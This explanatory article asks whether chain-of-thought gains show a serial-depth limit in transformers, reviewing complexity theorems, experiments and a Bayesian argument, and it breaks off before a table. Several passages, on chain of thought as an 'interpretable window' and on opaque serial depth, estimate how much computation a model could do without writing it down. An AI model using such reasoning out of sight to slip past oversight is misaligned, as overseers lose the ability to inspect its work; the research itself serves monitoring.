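# Chain-of-thought gains as evidence for a limit on serial depth in transformers

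## Background: what changes when a transformer writes its steps

A transformer is a type of neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models in use today are transformers. Many of them answer hard questions more accurately when they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. One possible explanation is that writing gives the model more serial depth, the number of computing steps that must follow one another because each needs the result of the one before. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute in sequence before it has to answer, and written steps let it do more. An improvement from chain of thought may therefore mean that the model had run out of serial depth, but writing also changes several other things, any of which could produce the improvement.

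### The forward pass

A transformer reads text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes how a transformer processes them. An input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, gathers information for each position from other positions. It scores how relevant each of them is, turns the scores into weights, and forms a weighted sum. The second part, a feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines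 the next token.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. Within a layer, the feed-forward work at all positions can happen at the same time. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* explains that this lets developers spread the training of very large transformers over many processors. The layers themselves must run in order, because each one after the first needs the output of the one before it. A twelve-layer network can therefore do a lot of work in one pass, but only twelve layers' worth of it in sequence, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

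To generate text, the model appends each new token to its input and runs again, so each pass can read the tokens that earlier passes produced. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a reset, in which an intermediate result's depth returns to zero once it becomes an input token, and the next pass can use every layer to build on it. Only the token is passed back to the first layer, not the rest of what the last layer computed.

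### Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting

Researchers had trained models to write out solutions to word problems since at least 2017. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) connected this practice to the forward pass. They suggested that language models do badly at arithmetic and at predicting a program's output partly because they have to produce the result in one pass, with the same amount of computation for easy and hard problems. They kept the same architecture and changed the task so that the model writes intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with no carry, and then 86.

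Nye and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to add numbers with one to eight digits. Models that wrote their steps in a scratchpad learned to add once they were above a certain size, while those without one failed even at the largest size. The scratchpad also raised the accuracy of a model trained to evaluate polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. Nye and colleagues suggested that writing might help because the model can take as long as a problem needs and can keep results in the text instead of in its internal vectors. They also suggested that each written token rounds the state of the computation to a definite symbol, which should stop small errors from building up. Only the extra processing time bears directly on serial depth.

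Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then got a similar effect without training. They put eight solved problems in the prompt and showed the working for each. In one, Roger starts with 5 balls and gets two cans of 3, which adds 6 and makes 11. The largest models they tested imitated the pattern, and their scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, more than doubled. Models much below 100 billion parameters gained nothing. Wei and colleagues also altered the prompts to find out which feature of the steps mattered.

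Some later authors distinguish "scratchpad" from "chain of thought". *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, reserves "scratchpad" for a workspace whose stored results later steps reuse. In both cases the model writes intermediate tokens before its answer and can read them back, so the distinction doesn't affect the argument about serial depth.

### Two problems by hand

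The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Take the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0. A model that answers directly reads the eight bits and an equals sign, and its next token has to be the answer, 1. A model with a chain of thought writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
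| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table goes bit by bit, but one can also count all the ones at once, get five, and note that five is odd. Attention is well suited to this because it can average over all positions in a single layer, and Li and colleagues found that one layer is enough to learn parity at the lengths they tried. Wei and colleagues posed the same problem in words: a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others do not, and the model must tell whether it is still heads up. The largest model, PaLM with 540 billion parameters, solved this without written steps when the problems had two people, as the examples in the prompt did, but failed with three or four. It seems very unlikely that a network of that size has too few layers to keep track of four flips.

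Permutation composition means finding the result of applying a list of rearrangements one after another. Write a permutation of five objects as the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. Li and colleagues combine two of them by a simple rule: take the entries of the running result in the order that the next permutation lists. With the running result 2 1 3 4 5 and the next permutation 2 3 4 5 1, one takes the second entry, then the third, fourth, fifth and first, and gets 1 3 4 5 2. For four permutations:

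| Next permutation | Running result |
|---|---|
| 2 1 3 4 5 | 2 1 3 4 5 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 1 3 4 5 2 |
| 1 3 2 5 4 | 1 4 3 2 5 |
| 5 4 3 2 1 | 5 2 3 4 1 |

In the direct condition, the model receives only the left-hand column and must produce 5 2 3 4 1. Counting doesn't help here because order matters. If the first two permutations were exchanged, the second running result would be 3 2 4 5 1. Some of the work can still happen in parallel. One round can combine the first permutation with the second and the third with the fourth, and another can combine the two results, so four permutations take two rounds instead of three. Eight permutations take three rounds and a thousand take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of permutations, while the number of layers stays fixed.

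Between the direct condition and the chain of thought, five things have changed together.

1. There are more serial steps: eight forward passes lead to the parity answer instead of one, so that a six-layer network has 48 layers in sequence instead of six.
2. There are more positions to compute in: nine for the direct parity answer, and sixteen by the time the model predicts the last running parity.
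3. Each step is smaller: a running parity depends on two bits, which allow four cases, whereas the direct answer depends on eight bits and 256 cases.
4. Training supplies more labels: eight correct bits for each string instead of one, and twenty correct numbers for each list of permutations instead of five.
5. The format is different: the text now contains results in a particular order and notation, which may be easier for the model to follow or closer to what it has seen before.

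An experiment that only compares the two conditions cannot separate the effects of these changes. Prompting removes part of the problem, because there is no training and the only additional labels are the worked steps in the examples, but the other changes remain. Li and colleagues saw this difficulty in their own experiments and wrote that someone might argue chain of thought has a statistical advantage because it gives the model more information about the function it has to learn.

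### Expressivity, learnability and teacher forcing

A model can fail at a task because no setting of its weights computes the required function, which is a limit on expressivity, or because training doesn't find a setting that does, which is a limit on learnability. The claim that transformers are limited by serial depth is about expressivity. It means that with too few layers, no setting of the weights computes the function. A low score after training doesn't establish this, because weights that work may exist even if training didn't find them.

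Nye and colleagues trained a model of about 137 billion parameters on 374 small programming problems and asked it to predict what Python programs would output. It got 10% right when it answered directly and 5% when it first traced the program line by line. Tracing gives a model more serial steps, so a shortage of steps cannot explain why it did worse. The tracing scores rose when the model had more programs to train on.

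A proof that transformers can solve a problem in principle does not imply that a language model will learn the solution, as Quanta Magazine points out. A proof that they cannot solve it means that no transformer of the kind in question gets every case right at every length. Such a transformer may still solve shorter or easier cases. For example, a network of reasonable depth can handle a list of four permutations, even if the theorems show that it cannot handle lists of unlimited length.

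Models are usually trained on written steps by teacher forcing, in which the model receives the problem along with the correct steps and predicts each token from the correct ones before it. The network can therefore learn all the steps in parallel, and each of the eight running parities is a small separate problem. The long serial computation happens only later, when the model has to read its own output. If it then gets the third running parity wrong and makes no other mistake, every later one is wrong too, including the answer. To save computation, Li and colleagues also supplied the correct chain in testing, but gave credit only when the model predicted every token of it correctly.

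### TC0, NC1 and P

Theorists measure serial depth with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. Depth is also the time the computation takes if every gate fires as soon as its inputs are ready. A complexity class is the set of problems that circuits or machines with certain resources can solve.

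TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. The circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially, for example as the square or cube of the input's length. Parity is in TC0 because majority gates can be used to count the 1s in the input.

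In NC1, each gate reads at most two inputs, and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of levels. Composing permutations of five objects is in NC1, by the pairing method above. It is also as hard as any problem in the class, because David Barrington proved in 1986 that a very shallow circuit can translate any NC1 problem into a question about such permutations.

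P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, with no restriction on depth. One example is the circuit value problem, in which the task is to find a circuit's output given its description and input values. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order. If a constant-depth circuit could solve this problem, TC0 would contain all of P.

TC0 lies inside NC1, and NC1 inside P. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (August 2026) list even the equality of TC0 and P as an open question, which a proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would also settle. The November separation described in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) concerns a different kind of circuit, which adds and multiplies polynomials. Under common assumptions about numerical precision, theorems place a transformer that answers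 in one pass inside TC0 and show that enough written steps let it compute more. It is therefore hard to attribute a chain-of-thought gain on parity to a shortage of layers, though such a shortage is a serious candidate explanation for a gain on long lists of permutations.

How a developer should fix a poor direct answer depends on its cause. If the model lacks serial depth, more examples will not help once the inputs are long enough, and the developer has to either use an architecture that computes more in sequence or let the model write out its steps. If suitable weights exist but training failed to find them, different data may be enough, such as more labels, smaller steps to learn from, or a better layout. The model might then answer directly, without the extra computation of generating the steps. The cause also matters for oversight. Wei and colleagues valued chain of thought partly as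 an "interpretable window" on how a model reached its answer. A model that cannot solve a problem in one pass has to put some of the computation into its output, which leaves at least something to inspect, but a model that needed the steps only to learn may later do the same work without writing them down.

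## Serial computation: what the theorems prove

### The longest path

The longest chain of dependent steps in a forward pass through L layers has about L steps, because information only moves up through the layers. It starts in the vector of an input token, and each layer can transform it in place or copy it to a later position. Either way it moves up one layer, so a path from the input to the answer crosses each layer once.

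The model can return a result to its first layer only by writing a token. If it writes T tokens before its answer, it makes T + 1 passes, each of which can depend on the one before, so the longest path has about L(T + 1) layers. In the parity example T is 7, which gives the 48 layers mentioned earlier for a six-layer network. A model doesn't use the whole path if its later tokens don't depend on the earlier ones. Between layers, every position passes on a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but between passes the model adds only one token, which carries at most 18 bits with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens.

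### Limits on a single pass

In these theorems, depth is the number of levels in a circuit, not the number of transformer layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each operation inside a layer and then joins these circuits in order. Each small circuit has constant depth and the number of layers is constant, so the whole circuit has constant depth.

The gates a circuit needs to simulate a transformer depend on the transformer's precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. To average over n positions, the transformer needs precision that grows with the logarithm of n, and the circuit needs majority gates. This places the transformer in TC0. If the precision is constant, AND, OR and NOT gates are enough, and the transformer falls into AC0, a provably smaller class defined like TC0 but without majority gates.

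Li and colleagues proved versions of both limits for networks that round after every addition, as real hardware does. Earlier proofs assumed that the network adds all the numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Those proofs relied on the order of the additions not affecting the result, but it can when the network rounds at every step.

No constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can compute parity without majority gates. A constant-precision transformer of fixed depth therefore fails at parity on long enough strings, but this result doesn't apply to one with logarithmic precision. The failure comes from being unable to count with so few bits, not from a lack of serial steps. It isn't obvious which model of precision suits real networks better, because they store numbers in a constant 16 or 32 bits, but the base-2 logarithm of a prompt length of 131,072 tokens is only 17.

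### What written steps add

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing about T tokens, one for the value of each gate. Their example has two inputs and two gates. Gate 3 inverts input 1, and gate 4 outputs 1 if input 2 and gate 3 are both 1. If input 1 is 0 and input 2 is 1, the transformer writes 1 for gate 3, then uses that value to write 1 for gate 4.

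1. The position vector at position 2 encodes the next gate's type, NOT, and the place of its input, position 1. Attention fetches the 0 from there, the feed-forward network inverts it, and the model writes 1.
2. The position vector at position 3 encodes AND, with inputs at positions 2 and 3. Attention fetches both values, which are 1, and the model writes 1. This is the circuit's output.

Each pass computes one gate, so the circuit can be arbitrarily deep. The position vectors encode the circuit's wiring, and their size must grow with the logarithm of n so that each position gets a different vector. The theorem also allows a different network for each input length. With polynomially many tokens, such networks solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-size circuits. This class is called P/poly, and it contains all of P.

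A token can also store the state of a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Running parity needs two states, and composing permutations of five objects needs 120. After each input symbol the model writes the new state, and the next pass combines that state with the next symbol, so an input of n symbols takes n tokens. A linear number of written steps is therefore enough for every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise.

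Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, extended the idea to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape with a moving head. Each token the network writes records one step of the machine, so t steps take t tokens. The network has nowhere to store the tape, so it reconstructs the symbol under the head at each step. It adds up the head's past movements to find its current position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote then. A single network handles inputs of every length. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P.

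The construction assumes an idealised transformer in which precision grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, attention divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest, a position cannot attend to itself, and the normalisation step can act on selected parts of a vector. Merrill and Sabharwal need the last two assumptions only to show what transformers can do, and their upper limits hold without them.

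The results by number of written tokens are:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within AC0 | Within TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Within AC0 | Within TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language | Every regular language, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | P/poly | P |

Another theorem by Li and colleagues resembles the path-length formula. If precision is logarithmic and the vectors' width may grow polynomially with n, a transformer that writes T tokens has exactly the power of a circuit with about T + 1 gates, where each gate can compute any function in TC0. Each pass corresponds to one of these gates, just as each pass adds L layers to the path. When T is zero, the class is exactly TC0, so TC0 is the tightest possible limit for networks this wide.

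### What the separations depend on

Permutation composition is the standard example of a problem that requires written steps, but for logarithmic precision the proof assumes the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1. Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth transformer can compose permutations of five objects with n written tokens and, under that conjecture, cannot do so without them. If TC0 and NC1 are equal, composition is in TC0, and a wide enough transformer of fixed depth could do it in one pass. For constant precision the result is unconditional, because AC0 provably cannot compose these permutations. But constant-precision transformers also can't compute parity without written steps, although parity is easy to compute in parallel, so the unconditional result doesn't separate problems that need serial steps from those that don't.

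The number of written steps matters too. Suppose a model reads 1,000 bits and writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, before it answers. Only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can check them all in parallel, using a copy of the network for each, and output the answer from the one chain whose tokens all match what the network would have produced. This circuit is about a thousand times larger than the network but hardly any deeper. If the number of tokens is proportional to the logarithm of n, the number of possible chains is polynomial in n, so the problem stays in AC0 or TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier proved a looser limit for logarithmic precision, and reported that they knew of no concrete reasoning problem where logarithmically many steps would help.

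The path-length formula counts 48 layers reached through written tokens the same as a stack of 48 layers, but the two are not equivalent. Writing log n tokens lengthens the longest path to about L(log n + 1) without letting the model solve any new class of problems. Adding layers does more. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that transformers whose number of layers grows with log n can recognise every regular language and decide whether a network contains a route between two nodes. If the usual conjectures hold, no fixed-depth transformer can do either in one pass. The difference probably arises because written tokens carry less information than the vectors passed between layers. A circuit can try every possible short string of tokens, but it can't try every possible set of vectors that one layer might pass to the next.

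The need for a long chain also doesn't prove that a problem is serial. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives minimum chain lengths for a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads a single position. Many of the problems it covers are in TC0, so they are not inherently serial. The minimums apply to the worst case, and it is an open question whether other kinds of transformer could learn much shorter chains for the same problems.

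### How far a fixed number of layers reaches

The limits on a single pass leave open at what length a fixed-depth transformer starts to fail. For permutation composition that length may be large, since the pairing method needs only six rounds for 64 permutations. Merrill and Sabharwal turned this method into a transformer that recognises any given regular language on inputs of length n, using four layers for each round and five more:

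layers = 4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

The brackets mean rounding up. For 64 permutations the formula gives 29 layers, fewer than the 32 in the smaller Llama 3.1 model. A model with 80 layers can run 18 rounds, enough for 262,144 permutations. Merrill and Sabharwal give figures of 107 items for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, which match the formula without rounding. If the network has to repeat the same block of layers in every round, each round takes eight layers instead of four.

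They also tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to compose the 60 even permutations of five objects, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 items. The models had the correct running result as a label at every position, but wrote no steps that they could read back. For each depth, Merrill and Sabharwal took the best model and recorded how far into the sequence it stayed at least 95% accurate. The results fit a straight line well:

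layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

According to this line, 13 layers are enough for 64 permutations, fewer than half as many as in the construction. Each doubling of the length requires about five more layers. Extra width helped much less. In six-layer networks, each doubling of the width added only about seven items to the length they could handle. The labels at every position may have made learning easier, so these numbers don't show how well models would do if trained only on final answers.

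The same trade-off appears in problems shaped like trees, such as finding the truth value of a nested logical formula. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025) proved in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* that a transformer can solve these with about one layer per level of the tree, if the position vectors encode the tree's structure. Each layer answers all the sub-questions on one level in parallel. A transformer of constant depth cannot solve the whole class in one pass unless TC0 equals NC1, but it can solve it by writing a number of tokens proportional to the number of nodes. A balanced formula with 1,024 truth values at the bottom has ten levels and 2,047 nodes. It needs about ten layers or a chain of thought about two thousand tokens long, so the length of a written solution can greatly exceed the problem's serial depth.

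### A limit without conjectures

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit without relying on any unproved statement about circuit classes. In their task, the prompt contains a query and tables for L functions. The model must apply the first function, pass its result and the next part of the query to the second function, and so on through all L. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order of use. Since a position can attend only to earlier ones, the positions that hold the function used last get no information about which of its entries will matter.

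In the proof, a row of players stands for the parts of the prompt, and they exchange messages of limited size for L rounds, one for each layer. Chen and colleagues show that if the messages are too small, the player who must give the answer receives the same messages for inputs that have different answers. An L-layer transformer therefore fails whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the size of each head's vectors, p is the number of bits of precision and n is the prompt length. A network with L + 1 layers can solve the task with very few parameters, and so can a one-layer network that writes L intermediate steps. This is a proven advantage for chain of thought, and it also shows that a single extra layer would do.

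The limit applies only to extremely long prompts. Rearranged, the condition is n ≥ (Hdp)^(2^(4L)), which is 10^48 tokens for a network with one layer and an Hdp of only 1,000. For models in use, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) calculates a minimum of about 10^(10^34.4) tokens for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers, and about 10^(10^77.8) for one with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. The benchmarks in that paper have prompts of 100 to 1,000 tokens. Real models may well fail at function composition on much shorter prompts than the theorem requires, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. It offers a mechanism by which written steps could help, and *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* also uses it this way.

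### Opaque serial depth

Another approach is to calculate the depth of a particular network directly. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* to find out how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable point. For an ordinary language model, they treat the input and output tokens as interpretable and everything between them as opaque, so the measure covers one forward pass.

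Researchers disagree about what counts as a layer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth by translating the network into a circuit of simple operations on at most two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Adding up k numbers takes about log₂ k levels, since the circuit can add them in pairs. The true depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit in general, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one circuit that computes the function, which gives an upper bound on the true depth.

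For Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 levels. Most of the depth comes from adding up the products in each layer's matrix multiplications.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a variant, which first appeared as a blog post in September 2026. They allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, and limit the circuit to 10^26 gates. They also define more exactly which points count as interpretable. The model's outputs there must be tokens that got their meaning from training on human-readable material, and later training must not turn those tokens into a code for some other kind of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of size d and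 a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Their bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490. An automatic calculator by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives 5,728 for the same model. The network has the same 26 layers throughout, and the bounds differ only because of which gates the researchers chose and how carefully they simplified the circuit. Such bounds are useful for comparing models under one set of rules, but they don't count steps of reasoning.

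The choice of interpretable points can matter even more. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated bounds of 8,978 to 21,235 for the Gemma 4 models. They also studied DiffusionGemma, a related model that writes a block of text at once and revises it over up to 48 rounds. Its bound is 23,571 if the information passed between rounds counts as interpretable, and 608,016 if it doesn't. They found that they could reduce this information to a few likely tokens per position without lowering the model's benchmark scores, which supports the smaller bound.

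A large bound doesn't mean the model can use all of that depth to reason. Sheffield and colleagues found an unusually high value for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and traced 12,200 levels of it to a repeated normalisation of 16 numbers, with no learned parameters. They regard this as a flaw in their measure. The measure also ignores most of what a model learns. If a developer trains a model to do in one pass what it previously wrote out in several steps, the model's opaque serial depth stays the same, because the architecture hasn't changed.

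The bound also doesn't show which tasks need a chain of thought. To show that a task needs one, we would have to know that every circuit of the permitted size for that task is deeper than the bound. Combining a list of permutations takes far less depth. A permutation of five objects fits into 32 bits, so a single gate can combine two of them under the rules of Sheffield and colleagues, and twenty levels of gates are enough to combine a million. The bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, which doesn't rule out such a circuit, although a real 26-layer transformer can't freely rearrange its additions and multiplications to carry it out.

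Opaque serial depth is more informative about changes in architecture. Sheffield and colleagues found that no open model with a written chain of thought had a depth above 17,000, and they estimate that ordinary scaling will double this depth only every three to four years. A model that fed its internal vectors back to the first layer 1,000 times before writing anything would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass, and the path-length formula would have to count its hidden passes as well as its written tokens. OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the model's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

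### One model and one task

The theorems' implications for a particular model, such as a 32-layer transformer that answers in one pass, depend on the task and the length of its inputs.

Parity is in TC0, so no theorem about depth rules out a transformer computing it. If a model fails at parity, the cause must be something else, such as its precision or its training.

Given sufficient width and the idealised attention of the construction, 29 layers are enough to compose 64 permutations, so a 32-layer model's failure at this length is poor evidence that it has too few layers. For 1,000 permutations the construction needs 45 layers, so it no longer guarantees that 32 are enough. The line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to trained models reaches 32 layers at almost exactly 1,000 items, although they tested only up to 24 layers. Too little depth becomes a reasonable explanation for failure at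 about this length, but it is unproved. Even if TC0 is smaller than NC1, the theorem implies only that 32 layers are too few at some length.

The case for a depth limit is stronger when the task is computing the output of a circuit with hundreds of levels, where there is no known way to make pairing help. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even a transformer whose number of layers grows as a power of log n cannot solve this problem in general, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution, which most theorists doubt. This result concerns growing inputs, so it gives no minimum number of layers for circuits of one fixed size.

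Even when an impossibility theorem applies, it doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose by answering directly. A model that gets only one input wrong at a given length has failed by the theorem's standard, but would score nearly 100% on a benchmark.

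## The argument from a chain-of-thought gain to a depth limit

### The missing premise

The argument runs as follows:

1. The model fails at a task when it answers directly.
2. It succeeds when it writes intermediate steps.
3. Writing steps adds serial computation.
4. Therefore, the model failed because it lacked serial computation.

An experiment can show that a transformer fails at a task without chain of thought and succeeds with it. The way transformers generate text means that writing out steps adds serial computation. But it also adds positions, breaks the task into smaller predictions, and changes the labels and the format. The conclusion that limited serial depth caused the failure therefore also requires the premise that none of these other changes would have produced the same gain.

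In at least one case, the three premises are true and the conclusion is false. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a graph in which several branches of equal length start from one node. The prompt names the node at the end of one branch, and the model must name the first node on that branch, so it has to trace the branch back to the start. They trained each model on branches of a single length, with only the final answer as a label. Language models trained on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. When the models could write out the steps, they learned to solve twenty-step problems in 20 training updates.

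The best models trained on five-step problems also did better than chance at six, seven and eight steps without writing anything, although their accuracy fell as the number of steps rose. So these networks had enough layers to handle the longer problems in one pass, but training directly on those problems had failed to find suitable weights. Xu and colleagues also added layers to a small transformer that they trained from scratch, and it still didn't learn the longer problems.

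### How far a gain should move us

Bayes' rule shows how little a gain may be worth as evidence. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a model's failure comes from a depth limit, and a 70% chance that it comes from something else that written steps would also fix. If the cause is a depth limit, we expect a gain with probability 0.95. If it is something else, we expect one with probability 0.90. After we observe a gain, the probability of a depth limit is

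(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.31

These numbers are illustrative, but a gain will always change the probability of a depth limit only slightly if it is about as likely under the other explanations. A gain of 60 percentage points is no stronger evidence than a gain of 20, unless large gains are more likely under a depth limit than under the other explanations.

Suppose we vary the number of layers and find that deeper models can answer directly on longer inputs. We might give this result a probability of 0.8 if there is a depth limit and 0.2 if there isn't, since extra layers also add parameters and could make a task easier to learn even without a limit. The same calculation then raises the probability of a depth limit from 30% to 63%.

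He, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Ceiling of a Task*. They trained small transformers to compose even permutations of five objects, with the correct running result as a label at every position but no written steps. Accuracy collapsed at 16 permutations for two-layer models and at 64 for four-layer models, while eight-layer models were still 88.6% accurate at 64. Models that wrote their steps solved every length up to 128. The evidence for a depth limit here comes from comparing direct answers at different depths, and the gain from writing steps adds very little.

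### Gains across tasks

The argument is stronger when it rests on a pattern of gains rather than a single gain. If written steps help mainly on serial tasks, and help more as the number of steps grows, the gains are less likely to come from a general benefit of writing more text. Li and colleagues found such a pattern in small transformers. Written steps helped most on tasks that theorists believe are serial, such as composing permutations and evaluating circuits, and they helped shallow networks most.

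Large language models show something similar. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

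Sprague and colleagues also tested how much of the gain comes from planning and how much from carrying out the plan. They had models write a plan first, such as a Python program for a word problem, and then either state the result at once or work through the plan in writing. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for less than half of the gain, and the models had to work through it to do well. This is consistent with a depth limit, but also with a model that can carry out the steps in one pass but often gets one wrong. An external solver that ran the plan usually did better still, so the models were making mistakes even when they wrote out every step. Chain of thought also gave no overall improvement on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining several facts, so a task with several steps does not always benefit.

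Tughanbulut Kurtulush tested the stronger argument in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. The study covers three models and five benchmarks, with 800 questions from each benchmark except HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. For direct answers, Kurtulush limited the output to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval. With chain of thought, the models could write up to 2,048. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

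| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen 2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

Kurtulush predicted and found large gains on the two mathematics benchmarks. Kurtulush also predicted that chain of thought would have no effect on accuracy on MMLU and ARC, or would even reduce it. It had no effect, but it did not reduce accuracy. The study also reports a correlation of 0.66 between depth and gain, but it scores depth as either 4 (GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) or 1 (MMLU and ARC), so the correlation can't show that gains rise steadily with depth.

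The breakdown by number of steps is more useful. Kurtulush counted calculator steps for GSM8K and equations for MATH. The accuracies of the largest model, in percent, were:

| | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, written steps | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, written steps | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |

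Direct accuracy falls with the number of steps, while accuracy with written steps hardly changes. The last GSM8K group has only 14 problems, and the model answered one correctly, so its true accuracy on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 31%. The study's similar breakdown for HumanEval is best ignored, because the direct scores there average 15.9%, which the appendix attributes to a scoring fault and corrects to 62.2%.

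The depth explanation doesn't easily account for the one-step column. On both benchmarks, written steps add about 43 points for problems counted as one step, which is nearly two-thirds of the gain on the longest MATH problems. The counts may miss some of the work, since multiplying two large numbers or turning a story into an equation takes several steps. But if so, the counts are a poor measure of serial demand, which also makes the trend across the columns harder to interpret.

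Kurtulush acknowledges several other weaknesses. The two conditions differ in total computation as well as in whether the model can write and reread its results, so the gains are equally consistent with a general benefit from more computation. Direct accuracy on ARC was already 82% to 95%, leaving little room for improvement. The models may also have seen MMLU and ARC questions in training, in which case their direct answers could come from memory. The small gains on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the questions need little serial computation.

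Memorised answers probably don't explain the mathematics results. Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with changed names and numbers, and the gains were still 60 to 65 points. The study concludes from this that the pattern comes from the architecture, but the test isn't evidence against the explanations that involve smaller steps, training labels or format.

### Errors that multiply

Direct accuracy can fall as the number of steps grows, even if the network has enough layers for all of them. Suppose a model carries out every step internally, each step fails independently with probability ε, and the answer is right only if all N steps are. From these assumptions, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives an accuracy of (1 − ε)^N. *Faith and Fate* (2023) had already used independent errors to explain why transformers do worse on larger problems.

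The table below assumes that each step succeeds with probability 0.8 inside a single pass and 0.99 when the model writes it down. A written step might be more reliable, for example, because the model has seen many similar ones in training.

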